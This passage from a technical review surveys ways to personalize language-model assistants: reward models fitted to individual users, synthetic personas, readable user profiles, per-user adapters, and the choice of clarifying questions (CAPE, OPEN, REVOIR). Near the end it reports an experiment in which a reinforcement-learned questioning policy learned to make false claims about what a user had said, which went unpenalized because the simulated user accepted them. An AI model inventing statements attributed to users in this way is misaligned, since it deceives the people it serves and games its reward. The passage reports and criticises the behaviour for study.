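Learning the starting weights at least prevents personalization from reducing accuracy. Fitting each user's weights separately instead lowered accuracy on new PRISM users to 63.1%, below that of the shared reward. A separate fit to a few choices can overfit to noise, while taking one short step from a good starting point limits how much that noise can change the weights.

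### Does the reweighting help the worst-served users?

For the tenth of new PRISM users whom the system predicted worst, accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 37.2% without the reweighting and 36.1% without meta-learning. Because these users were selected by their test results, luck alone could put their accuracy below 50%, even if the system hadn't learned their preferences backwards. If every user had ten test comparisons and the system had a 65% chance of predicting each one correctly, the unluckiest tenth would still score about 37%. The PRISM figures therefore can't show that any particular kind of user is badly served. Reddit annotators have far larger test sets, and the method also did better than its rivals on the worst-predicted users there, though with only 40 people.

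Putting more weight on hard users helped only up to a point. When training concentrated on the hardest 10% of each batch instead of the hardest half, overall accuracy fell and the worst-served users also did worse. One likely reason is that a high loss can come from inconsistent choices as well as unusual tastes, and putting extra weight on inconsistent users makes the model fit noise.

### Putting the choices in the prompt

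FSPO, the method of Singh and colleagues, puts the user's labelled choices in the prompt before the new request. The model adapts to the user from these examples, without a vector or personal weights. Any language model can do this to some extent, but training improves its ability to do so.

At each step, training samples a user, places some of that user's choices in the prompt and tests the model on another of their comparisons. The loss, called IPO, is

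$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2, \qquad h = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ includes the request and the user's earlier choices, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model writes response $y$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The quantity $h$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the response this user chose and away from the one they rejected. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $h = 5$, where the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 148 times what they were before this training. This fixed target keeps training from raising the odds without limit. The method uses no separate reward model, because it directly trains the model that will write the answers.

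In a further version, the model reads the user's choices, writes a short description of the user, and then answers using both. In one example, a user prefers taking the children to a museum over a bar crawl, so the model describes them as family-oriented and later suggests a quieter part of Mexico over Cancún's nightlife. To train the description step, the researchers show the model pairs of descriptions and reward the one closer in meaning to the user's true description. Eight yes/no choices carry at most eight bits of information, so any further detail in the description has to come from patterns in the training population.

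### How the synthetic users were made

True descriptions exist only because the training users are invented. Singh and colleagues used language models to generate over a million preferences for three tasks. One is writing reviews of films, series and books for people who want them positive or negative, and short or long. Another is explaining things to people with different levels of education. The largest, Roleplay, covers everyday questions from 1,500 invented people, whom the researchers created as follows:

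1. They combined an age group, a region and a gender, and had a model write 30 short personal descriptions for each combination.
2. They generated questions that anyone might ask, along with some tied to a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement.
3. For each question, a model listed different viewpoints and then wrote a response from each. Ordinary sampling had produced near-copies. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same, the average pair of responses scored 0.94. With viewpoints and several different models it scored 0.71.
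4. A language model read a person's description and chose between two responses. It saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which the order affected the choice.
5. If the description didn't settle the matter, the model chose at random and added a detail to the description, so that later choices would agree. Otherwise the same person might prefer vegan recipes in one comparison and a steakhouse in the next.

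The last step made the users far more consistent. The average uncertainty in a choice fell from 0.64 to 0.13 nats, roughly the difference between making the same choice 66% and 97% of the time. The researchers also regenerated data when users disagreed with each other too much, because a model can apply what it learned from one user to another only if they have something in common. Both steps produce good training data, but they also produce users whose preferences are easier to learn than those of people who waver.

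### What the 87% measures

Singh and colleagues report that a language-model judge chose FSPO's responses over those of Llama 3.2 3B, the small model they started from, 87% of the time on average across the three tasks. Llama answered with no information about the user. The Roleplay results for new users and new questions show what contributes to a win rate like this.

| Method | Win rate against the untrained model |
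|---|---|
| User's choices in the prompt, no training | 63.2% |
| VPL | 67.3% |
| Trained on everyone's choices, no user information | 72.4% |
| FSPO | 82.6% |
| FSPO with a written description | 90.3% |
| Untrained model given the true description | 90.9% |

A model given no information about the individual won 72.4% of the time because it had learned what these users prefer on average. More than half of FSPO's lead over 50% could therefore come from those average preferences. Using the individual's choices added about 10 points, and the written description added nearly 8 more. These results are much stronger evidence of personalization than the reward-model results on PRISM, although these users are much easier to personalize for.

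The near-tie with the oracle in the last row is less significant than it seems because the oracle condition used the untrained model, which had the right description but none of the general improvement that training brings. A trained model with the true description might well have beaten 90.9%. The judge also saw the user's description when picking a winner, which favours a method that learns to reconstruct that description and tailor its responses to it.

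Training mattered less on the explanation task. When users differed only in education, which had five levels, the untrained model won 92.4% of the time with the user's choices in its prompt, and FSPO raised this to 97.8%. A few choices between an explanation for a child and one for an expert make the person's preference obvious, and a capable model may not need special training to infer it.

The three mechanisms leave different things to store and break down in different ways:

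| Method | Kept for each user | Work when a user arrives | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPL | A vector | One pass through the encoder | Everyone gets nearly the same vector |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Two weights | One gradient step | The step is too small to matter, or no mixture of the base functions fits |
| FSPO | The labelled choices, and any description | Reading them, and perhaps writing the description | The description is wrong, and every answer follows it |

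The example choices FSPO uses also take up space in the prompt on every request, so much of its training data uses shorter responses to make them fit.

### Profiles that a person can read

A written description has an advantage that a vector lacks, since the user can read it and object. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, produce one for real people, who come with no true description to train on. Their method, SynthesizeMe, checks its guesses against the user's own choices:

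1. A language model sees two responses, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The system keeps the explanation if the guess was right. It repeats this on ten random selections of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some choices it had put aside.
2. The model turns those explanations into a short profile.
3. With the profile in view, it searches again for the past choices that are most useful as examples. The profile and the examples then go into the prompt of a model that predicts the user's next choice.

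Testing whether explanations lead to correct guesses about a user's choices is a weak check when data is scarce. When there are two options, a wrong explanation still leads to the right guess half the time. If only three of the user's choices can be set aside for the check, and ten sets of explanations are no better than coin tosses, there is a 74% chance that at least one set gets all three right.

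The researchers tested it on 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots, and on 723 PRISM users. They kept only comparisons that five language-model judges tended to disagree on, so that taste would matter. The table shows the percentage of choices predicted correctly with Llama 3.3 70B.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with no user information | 56.7 | 54.4 |
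| Profile only | 53.7 | 53.8 |
| Examples only | 62.0 | 57.8 |
| Profile and examples | 62.0 | 57.0 |
| Shared reward model, trained on other users | 71.5 | 63.5 |
| The same, trained with profiles | 72.2 | 64.0 |

With this model, the readable profile added nothing beyond what the examples provided. Profiles seemed to help a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on Chatbot Arena, with 61.6% for profile and examples against 55.1% for examples alone, although the margins of error are about 4 points each way. The profiles in that test were written using instructions developed with the larger model. A shared reward model beat every version of the judge, and adding profiles to it changed the results by less than the margin of error. The reward model learned from thousands of other people's choices, which a new product wouldn't have.

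The profiles may be too general to help much. When PRISM participants signed up, they wrote a sentence or two about what they wanted from a chatbot. Ryan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each participant's statement matched their profile. It found a strong match for 56% of the profiles from the 70B model, but also for about 46% when it compared the statement with a random person's profile. Much of the text evidently fits nearly anyone. The most common themes in the Chatbot Arena profiles were analytical depth, structured information, curiosity and accuracy, and probably few users would ask for less accuracy.

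*RLPF* (2024) trains the model that writes the user's profile. This model summarizes the user's past activities, and another language model uses the summary to predict the user's next activity. The first model gets a reward if the prediction is right and a second reward based on the summary's length. This method doesn't need ground-truth descriptions of users, but it rewards any summary that predicts well, so a stereotype that is right about most people would get a higher reward than an honest statement that there is little evidence.

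### Does each user need a private adapter?

Instead of using a short profile, some methods train part of the model separately for each person. This part is an adapter, usually a LoRA, which is a small set of extra parameters that changes how a frozen language model behaves. OPPU, one such method, trains 4.19 million of these parameters per user, which take up about 8 megabytes. In *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (October 2026), Sui, Malla and colleagues examined how much of such an adapter is specific to its user.

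One study looked for directions of change that recur across adapters trained separately for different users. On four tasks, 32 directions learned from some users' adapters, under 1% of the total, captured 54% to 68% of the change in other users' adapters. Random directions captured 0.8%. Adapters trained on random groupings of the data also had a lot in common, though 14 to 21 percentage points less, so part of the overlap reflects the task rather than the users.

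LINEUP trains a shared bank of 32 small adapters. A user's history determines which adapters are used, and the current request determines how they are combined, so the same person can get different adjustments for different requests. Only eight numbers are trained separately for each user. They start from an estimate based on the history and change over ten training steps. These numbers take up 16 bytes, but the system also has to store the history, or a summary of it, to select the adapters.

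The history consists of past examples of the user's work, not choices between responses. In one task from LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks, the model sorts an author's news articles into 15 categories, given past articles by that author with their categories. Sui and colleagues limited the histories of 49 new users to their earliest records, and the table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Method | One record | Full history, 220 records on average |
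|---|---|---|
| No personalization | 78.3% | 78.3% |
| Retrieval of past records into the prompt | 75.0% | 81.7% |
| PerFit, a personal shift in the model's activity | 67.9% | 81.8% |
| OPPU, a private adapter | 79.3% | 80.1% |
| LINEUP | 80.6% | 82.2% |

With only one record from a user, retrieval and PerFit did worse than a model that ignored the user, PerFit by more than 10 points. With the full history, both were nearly as good as LINEUP. A developer who tested only on users with long histories would not see how poorly these methods do on new users.

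LINEUP does improve results with one record, but the gain may not be very personal, because its shared adapters also respond to the request and could improve answers for everyone. Results from a second task, writing headlines in an author's style, make this more likely. LINEUP scored 0.219 on a measure of word overlap with one past headline and 0.222 with the full history, compared with 0.186 without personalization. Either one headline reveals almost everything about an author's style, or most of the improvement has little to do with the author. In a separate test on tagging films, fitting the eight numbers raised accuracy only from 63.9% to 64.5%, so most of the accuracy came from the shared parts.

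### Does it work only for users like those in training?

The main objection to this training is that it teaches a model which preferences tend to occur together in a particular population. Suppose that 95% of the training users who like short answers also want plain language. A model trained to predict held-out choices should then be 95% sure that anyone who picks a short answer wants plain language. If a hospital adopts the assistant and only 30% of its staff who like short answers want plain language, the model would be wrong about the other 70%, with the same confidence. Training doesn't penalize this error, because the query sets came from the same population as the rest of the training data.

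Most tests on "unseen" users provide little evidence about how well these methods work for people unlike the training users. Meta Reward Modeling predicted 65.3% of choices for PRISM users in its training set and 65.2% for new ones, but the researchers had divided one group of participants at random, so the new users resembled the old ones by design. The new Roleplay users likewise came from the same process that produced the training users. These tests show only that the methods don't depend on having a particular person in the training set.

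The review task also includes users who blend the traits seen in training, such as wanting reviews that are both positive and long. With eight examples, FSPO's win rate was 80.4% for the kinds of user it had trained on and 73.6% for the blended ones. With written descriptions, the rates were 92.3% and 84.6%. These drops of 7 or 8 points are modest, but a user with an unfamiliar trait would be harder to adapt to.

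Singh and colleagues answer the objection with an idea from robotics. Engineers train a robot in many simulated worlds, varying conditions such as lighting and friction, in the hope that the real world will resemble one more variation. Sufficiently varied synthetic users might cover real people in the same way, and the researchers later tested FSPO with human participants. But the argument holds only if the synthetic users vary in the ways real people do. A million preferences from 1,500 synthetic users can still leave out a trait that none of the user descriptions mention.

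There is some evidence that a narrower skill, writing user profiles, transfers between real populations. Ryan and colleagues used PRISM, where people mostly discussed values and controversial subjects, to develop instructions for writing profiles. The same instructions worked on Chatbot Arena, where people asked about whatever they liked. The facts in each profile still came from that user's own choices.

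Adapting to new topics or tasks is a separate problem from adapting to new people. FSPO was tested on new questions, but they were of the same general kind as those in training, and its researchers deliberately left out preferences about values. LINEUP trains its shared adapters separately for each task, and Sui and colleagues leave transfer between tasks to future work. As built, a system that had learned how someone writes headlines would have to start again if the same person asked it to paraphrase a message.

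## Which question should the system ask next?

Most of the methods so far work with whatever choices a user has already made, but PReF picks which pairs of responses to show. Active querying extends this to questions in general, choosing each one based on what the answer is likely to reveal.

### What an answer is worth

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the user from hearing the answer to a question. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$, which is one bit for a fair coin and zero for a certainty. If $\theta$ is what the system wants to know about the user and $a$ is the answer to question $q$, then

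$$\mathrm{IG}(q) = H(\theta) - \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[H(\theta \mid q,a)\big] = H(a \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[H(a \mid q,\theta)\big]$$

The two forms give the same number. The first compares uncertainty about the user before and after the answer. The second takes the uncertainty about the answer and subtracts the part that would remain even if the system knew the user perfectly.

Suppose that half the people who ask about back pain are technical readers and half are plain readers. The assistant can ask one of two questions:

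| Question | Technical readers who say yes | Plain readers who say yes | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the type is known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shall I use the medical names for the muscles? | 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Shall I include an example from sport? | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The assistant assigns a 50% probability to a "yes" on each question. But a "yes" to the first raises the probability that the reader is technical from 50% to 90%, while a "yes" to the second leaves it at 50%.

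A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the question whose answer is hardest to predict. It rates these two questions equally. If 20% of plain readers said yes to medical names, the overall share of yes answers would be 55% and the uncertainty would fall slightly, to 0.99 bits. Uncertainty sampling would then pick the useless sport question, even though the medical one would still provide 0.40 bits of information.

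*BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson et al., 2025) illustrates the same problem with a game of guessing a famous person. It is hard to predict whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal, but it would be just as hard if you knew who the person was. In the paper's made-up figures, asking that question gains 0.01 bits of information, while asking whether the person is European gains 0.80.

The rules agree when a user's type completely determines the answer, because the subtracted term is then zero. Uncertainty sampling has an advantage when the system's response depends directly on the user's answer. The answer to the sport question doesn't reveal the user's type, but it determines whether to include a sporting example.

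To calculate information gain, a system needs a set of questions to choose from and a prediction of how each kind of user would answer each one.

### Letting a language model write the questions

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) introduced GATE, an early method in which GPT-4 chooses what to ask the user and then predicts the user's decisions from the transcript. GPT-4 is prompted to ask informative questions, but GATE keeps no explicit estimate of the user's preferences and doesn't calculate how much a question would reveal.

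In one study, 388 people each spent five minutes conveying their preferences through one method, then made decisions on new cases. GPT-4 asked people to judge invented examples, answer yes/no questions or answer open-ended ones. For comparison, other participants wrote a short paragraph describing their preferences. The three tasks covered which articles people would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept.

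Questioning improved predictions in all three tasks, although in the email address task only the invented examples gave a significant gain. It beat the self-written paragraph less consistently, in six of ten comparisons at the end of the session and in seven of ten on a measure that also rewarded speed. Yes/no questions beat the paragraph in every task, but the bread task had too few participants to rule out chance.

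People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a paragraph, and often less demanding. Some of the paragraphs were misleading. For example, one participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu.

Piriyakulkij, Kuleshov and Ellis (2023), in *Active Preference Inference using Language Models and Probabilistic Reasoning*, added the missing calculation. In their test, a shopper wants one of ten similar products, such as hair serums, and the system may ask only yes/no questions. It works as follows:

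1. GPT-4 proposes eight questions.
2. For each question and product, GPT-4 gives an answer a score of 1 if it fits the product description and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The system asks the question that should leave the least uncertainty about which product the shopper wants.
4. It rules out every product that doesn't fit the answer and treats the rest as equally likely.

A yes/no question that divides ten products evenly gains one bit of information, while one that separates a single product from the other nine gains 0.47 bits. Across 150 shopping tasks, this method did better after three questions than ordinary prompting did after four. It had little room to improve after that, since four yes/no answers are enough to tell ten products apart.

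The 0/1 scores are the weak point. They make information gain equal to uncertainty about the answer, and they don't allow for mistakes, so a shopper who misreads one question permanently rules out the right product. The test showed little of this problem because GPT-4 also simulated the shopper.

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, used probabilities instead. Their system, OPEN, has GPT-4 name ten features of a news article that readers may care about, such as whether it discusses science, and rank them by importance. It then draws imaginary readers, each with a weight for every feature, using a wider range of weights for higher-ranked features. Each question compares two options with two features each, so there are 990 possible comparisons. OPEN picks the one with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 puts it into words with a sample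 article for each option.

After the user chooses, OPEN reweights each imaginary reader by the Bradley–Terry probability that the reader would have made the same choice. It then draws a new set of imaginary readers from a bell curve fitted to the reweighted ones. A choice that an imaginary reader would probably not have made lowers that reader's weight but doesn't rule them out.

About 40 people tried each version for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of real newspaper articles. The researchers mixed parts of different systems so they could judge the questions and the predictions separately. When GPT-4 and the Bayesian model both worked from OPEN's questions, the Bayesian model predicted people's choices better. When the Bayesian model made all the predictions, OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions than those GPT-4 chose.

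But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its own open-ended questions did far better than either kind of comparison. Free-text answers probably carry more information, but OPEN's Bayesian model can't use them. OPEN still had the best overall result, though the study covered one task and used different people in each condition.

Asking participants to rank the ten features by importance was a poor substitute for the Bayesian model, because those rankings predicted their choices poorly. Predictions also became less accurate when the researchers reduced OPEN's learned weights to a ranking, so the exact size of the weights seems to matter.

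Language models also do not reliably keep track of what they have learned. Choudhury and colleagues found that GPT-4o often suggested possibilities that contradicted earlier answers and became too confident too early. Both problems worsened as the conversation went on. BED-LLM therefore discards any possibility that fits an earlier answer badly and treats the others as equally likely. In games of 20 Questions, BED-LLM's success rate was an average of 37.4 percentage points higher than that of simple prompting.

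*APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) applied a similar method to a robot that puts groceries in a fridge. The robot watches two demonstrations, and a language model suggests preferences that would explain them. The robot then asks yes/no questions until one arrangement is close to the best under every preference that is still likely, so it doesn't ask about differences that wouldn't change where the food goes. In 100 cases with a simulated user, it found the right preference 58% of the time after an average of 2.15 questions. The other methods tested were less accurate, and those that asked questions needed more of them.

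### Learning which preferences go together

In all these systems, a language model suggests what might matter to a new user, but the systems have no data on which preferences tend to occur together. Bose and colleagues built CAPE to use such data and presented it at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. The February version of their paper, *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (2026), called the system PEP.

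CAPE learns from complete profiles of earlier users, which record what each person wants on every criterion. The general version assumes a hidden variable $z$ that describes the user and links the preferences together. After the user gives answer $v_t$ to a question about criterion $a_t$, Bayes' rule updates the system's beliefs:

$$p(z \mid h_t) \;\propto\; p(z \mid h_{t-1}) \times p(v_t \mid z, a_t)$$

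Here $h_t$ is the list of questions and answers so far, and all the probabilities are specific to the task. In one version, $z$ is the user's type, and the calculation works like the example with technical and plain readers.

A second version, Bayesian linear regression, did better on every dataset and produced the main results. It predicts each criterion from the user's answers about the others:

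$$v_c = \beta_c^\top z + \epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

In this version, $z$ is a numerical record of the answers. It has two entries for each of the other criteria, one for whether the system has asked about it and one for the answer. The system considers 15 criteria per problem, so each regression has 28 inputs and an intercept. The regressions for the roughly 400 criteria in the experiment have about 12,000 parameters, compared with 8 billion in the language model that CAPE was tested against.

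Suppose that, among earlier users, each point below 3 on "conversational tone" was associated with 0.6 more points on "formal definitions". If the average rating for formal definitions is 3, the system predicts that a new user who rates conversational tone at 1 will rate formal definitions at 4.2. The system can act on that prediction or check it by asking about formal definitions next. It needs no retraining for a new user, because the weights stay fixed and only the list of answers grows.

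After five questions, CAPE fills in the other ten criteria from its predictions. It passes the whole profile to a separate language model, which writes the response.

### How much did five questions add?

The experiment used simulated users from PrefDisco and four sets of problems: medical exam questions (MedQA), competition mathematics (AIME), social situations (SocialIQA) and common sense (CommonsenseQA). GPT-4.1 judged how well each response matched the user's true profile. The scores below are scaled so that the generic response is 0 and the oracle is 100.

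| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |
| CollabLLM, trained for conversation in general | 20.3 | 26.4 | 24.8 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Population average, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| CAPE | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |

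CAPE's five questions add between 4.2 and 5.8 points over the population average, which requires no questions. That is roughly one point per question. The gain appears on all four datasets and is larger than the variation between trials, so it is probably real for these users. However, the population average alone reaches more than nine-tenths of CAPE's score. Bose and colleagues emphasize CAPE's 12-point lead over reinforcement learning, but the population average also beats reinforcement learning by 7 points.

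The prompted model lacks that starting point. It asks questions and passes on only the preferences it has evidence for, so the model that writes the response uses neutral defaults for everything else. Its average of 25 suggests that a few answers help little unless the system knows what other people want.

Reinforcement learning needed 2.5 times as many questions as CAPE to reach the same score on AIME and seven times as many on MedQA. On the other two datasets, it couldn't match CAPE's one-question score even after 15 questions. Much of the gap on those two datasets comes from CAPE's better starting point, because the population average had already beaten the main reinforcement-learning results there without asking any questions.

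### Does the choice of question matter?

Bose and colleagues measured adaptivity to test whether a system responds to what users tell it. They compared two users with the same history who gave different answers to the same question, and checked how often the system's next question differed.

| Method | MedQA | AIME | SocialIQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | 17.3% | 29.1% | 28.7% | 22.4% |
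| CollabLLM | 28.3% | 44.3% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 21.4% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 21.6% |
| CAPE | 49.2% | 39.4% | 61.8% | 43.3% |

In one example, two users ask why someone might walk to work instead of driving. One strongly wants a conversational tone and the other strongly doesn't. CAPE next asks the first about humour and the second about formal definitions, and it finds all three main preferences for each user. The reinforcement-learned policy asks both about academic citations and finds one preference for the first user and none for the second.

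High adaptivity doesn't prove the questions are good. CollabLLM adapts more often than CAPE on AIME but scores 26.4 there, because its follow-up questions cover general topics such as the user's background. A system that picked each question at random from the remaining criteria would score above 90% on adaptivity, since two random picks from more than ten criteria rarely match. CAPE's version for AIME and SocialIQA also chooses questions partly at random, which may account for some of its adaptivity there.

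Random questions did almost as well as carefully chosen ones. On the judge's original 1-to-5 scale, CAPE scored only 0.01 lower with random questions than with its best selection rule on each dataset. Information gain and uncertainty sampling were also practically tied. In a separate comparison, chosen questions closed 24% of the gap to the oracle after five turns, while random ones closed 21% and needed a sixth turn to catch up.

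The correlations mattered much more. When the researchers removed them, so that an answer about one criterion gave no information about the others, performance stayed near the population average no matter how many questions the system asked.

The choice of question may have made so little difference because the criteria are strongly correlated, so almost any answer helps predict the rest of the profile. Any question also reveals at least the criterion it asks about, and five questions cover a third of the 15. It could also matter that CAPE picks one question at a time and doesn't plan a sequence, but Bose and colleagues, who didn't test planning, expect it to help little when each answer is already so informative about the other criteria.

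The way CAPE estimates information may also contribute. The regression version looks for the criterion whose answer would most reduce the variance of its predictions for the others, an approach similar to that of *NBQ* (2026), a method for choosing profiling questions. CAPE calculates the variance of a prediction as

$$\mathrm{Var}[v_c \mid h_t] = z^\top \Sigma_c z + \sigma^2$$

where $\Sigma_c$ is the uncertainty that remains in the regression weights after training. Suppose two criteria each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Learning the user's preference on one should cut the variance of the other to 0.19. In this formula, however, $\sigma^2$ is the same before and after the answer, and the first term reflects how much the system knows about its own weights. The formula may therefore miss much of what an answer reveals about the user. Uncertainty sampling uses the same variance,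 so a better estimate might separate the selection rules more clearly.

### Why reinforcement learning settled on a fixed list

The reinforcement-learning baseline used GRPO, in which the language model holds several conversations about the same task. The system scores the final response in each conversation and makes the model more likely to ask the questions from the higher-scoring conversations. On AIME, the trained model asked every user the same questions.

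The researchers looked at eight users with different profiles on one medical problem. The policy asked all eight about hands-on verification, storytelling and error prevention, in that order, although only one of them had any of the three among their main preferences. One user, a violin maker, wanted the symptoms grouped into patterns and wanted to go through the material at his own pace. The policy didn't ask him about either preference, and he had no strong preference on four of the five things it did ask about.

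The whole conversation gets one score, so if five questions lead to a response rated 4.1, the score doesn't show which question helped. Suppose a good follow-up raises the rating by 0.05, while ratings vary by 0.3 between conversations for other reasons. Making that difference twice its standard error would take nearly 300 conversations with the follow-up and as many without it. Those conversations would test only one follow-up to one answer, and different answers call for different follow-ups. Questions that do fairly well on average receive a steadier reward, so training tends to converge on them.

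Bose and colleagues argue from this that reinforcement learning needs exponentially more data as the number of questions grows. With 20 criteria and five questions, there are

$$20 \times 19 \times 18 \times 17 \times 16 = 1{,}860{,}480$$

possible sequences. Learning the correlations takes a number of answers that grows roughly with $K C^2 V$, where $K$ is the number of user types, $C$ the number of criteria and $V$ the number of possible answers to each. That figure doesn't depend on how many questions the system later asks.

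The argument makes the strong assumption that reinforcement learning receives only the final score and has to try a large share of the sequences. A language model can apply what it learns from one sequence to similar ones, so it may need to try far fewer. The argument also assumes that complete profiles are available and that the belief model describes the population well. The smaller figure is what is needed to learn the correlations, and learning them doesn't guarantee the best sequence of questions. The argument gives a good reason to expect trouble with a single final score, but it doesn't prove that reinforcement learning must fail.

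Experiments that reward each question separately support the narrower conclusion. Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small models to play 20 Questions. During training, they measured the probability $b_t$ that the model gave to the secret word after each answer and based the reward on

$$\log \frac{b_t}{b_{t-1}}$$

A question that raises this probability from 1% to 4% earns twice the reward of one that raises it from 4% to 8%. The model is not penalized when the probability falls, and it still gets a reward for winning.

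With the extra signal, a model of 4 billion parameters reached a success rate of 33.7%, compared with 24.4% when training rewarded only the outcome and 13.3% before reinforcement learning. It also stopped repeating questions sooner. Rewarding only the outcome still improved the success rate, so a sparse reward doesn't always lead to collapse.

Other researchers have reached the same conclusion. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) adds a reward for what each question reveals and another for what it leads to later in the conversation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that a model trained with a single final reward may also learn to ask too few questions when each one carries a penalty.

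These results make the comparison between CAPE and reinforcement learning harder to interpret. CAPE had a separate model of the correlations and learned from a label for every criterion, while the reinforcement learning method had neither. Bose and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which reinforcement learning would use CAPE's belief model and get a reward after each question.

In a variant where simulated users answered in full sentences, the policy also learned to open its questions with false claims about what the user had said. It told the violin maker, "You mentioned you have a social learning energy preference," although he had not mentioned one. The simulated user accepted the claim, so the policy received no penalty for inventing it. Real users would probably object, which raises the wider question of how well simulated users represent them.

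### What CAPE needs before it can ask

CAPE can ask only about criteria already on its list, so its questions won't reveal anything else a user cares about. Users in the experiment answered on a fixed scale or said they had no strong preference, so CAPE didn't have to interpret free text, which seemed very useful in the tests of OPEN.

The complete profiles are harder to get. The simulated users in the experiment came with them, but a company would have to ask real people about every criterion, which takes fifteen answers. MovieLens once required that many from newcomers, and some gave up. CAPE moves this work from new users to earlier ones, who could be paid for it, but their answers would contain mistakes that the simulated profiles don't.

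The company might also have to repeat the work for new kinds of problem. Across the four datasets, different problems shared only 3% to 8% of their criteria, so correlations learned on one problem would rarely apply to another. A language model could suggest rough averages for a new task, as it did for travellers and car buyers, but CAPE's questions help little without data on which preferences are correlated.

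## When should an assistant ask, guess or give a generic answer?

CAPE always asks five questions before it answers. Someone with a quick request may not want to answer any, so an assistant has to decide whether a question is worth asking.

### The value of each option

Suppose someone asks about back pain, and the assistant is 70% sure that they want a plain explanation rather than a clinical one. A response that matches what they want scores 1, and a mismatch scores 0. A generic response, with a plain summary and a little clinical detail, scores 0.75 with either kind of reader. Guessing scores 0.70 on average, so the generic response is better, even though the guess would probably be right. If the assistant asks and gets an accurate answer, it scores 1 minus a penalty for inconveniencing the user with a question. Asking is therefore best if that penalty is below 0.25.

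More generally, let $p$ be the assistant's confidence in its guess, $g$ the value of the generic response, $c$ the cost of the question and $L$ the harm done by a mismatch. The assistant should ask when

$$1 - c > \max\big(p - (1-p)L,\; g\big)$$

| Confidence | Harm from a mismatch | Value of guessing | Value of the generic response | Ask if the question costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
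| 90% | 0 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 4 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

A question adds less when the assistant is more confident about the user's preference, and more when a wrong guess would do more harm. With a harm of 4, guessing beats the generic response only if the assistant is more than 95% sure.

Stakes also rise when the whole task matters more. If every response in the first row were worth ten times as much, a question would be worth asking as long as its downside was below 2.5. The annoyance of being asked probably doesn't grow tenfold, so asking a question can be reasonable before giving medical advice even if it would be tiresome before recommending a film.

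These figures apply when the user answers accurately. If the answer is right only 80% of the time, asking at 70% confidence is worth 0.845 before subtracting the penalty for asking, which must be below 0.095 for the question to be worthwhile. If the user answers "plain", the assistant's confidence rises to 90% and it writes the plain version. If the user answers "technical", the assistant is only 63% sure that the user wants technical detail, so it should still give the generic response.

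Unlike information gain, the rule gives a question no credit for removing uncertainty that makes no difference to what the assistant writes.

### When the user can correct a wrong guess

In a chat, the user can correct the first response, for example by saying that it was too technical. Suppose that a correction always leads to the right response but lowers its value to the user by 0.2. Guessing at 70% confidence then has an expected value of $1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.94$, so asking is better only if the question lowers the value by less than 0.06. The threshold is this low because every user has to answer the question, while only the 30% whom the assistant misjudged have to correct a guess.

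Guessing works only if the user notices a wrong guess and can undo it. A patient who gets an explanation that is too technical can ask for a simpler one, but a payment to the wrong friend is harder to reverse.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes REVOIR, a system that decides before each reply whether to ask a question or act immediately. A language model lists several things the user might want and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the user's answers to some candidate questions and estimates how good its response would be after each answer. It also simulates acting immediately, including any correction the user might make, and estimates how good the result would be. It asks only if asking has the higher estimated value after accounting for drawbacks.

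When simulated users could correct its answers to a set of ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked less, and the total number of questions and corrections fell. The total rose for every other method tested. Higher reasoning effort didn't give ordinary reasoning models the same judgement about when to ask. They asked very little, and their answers didn't consistently improve.

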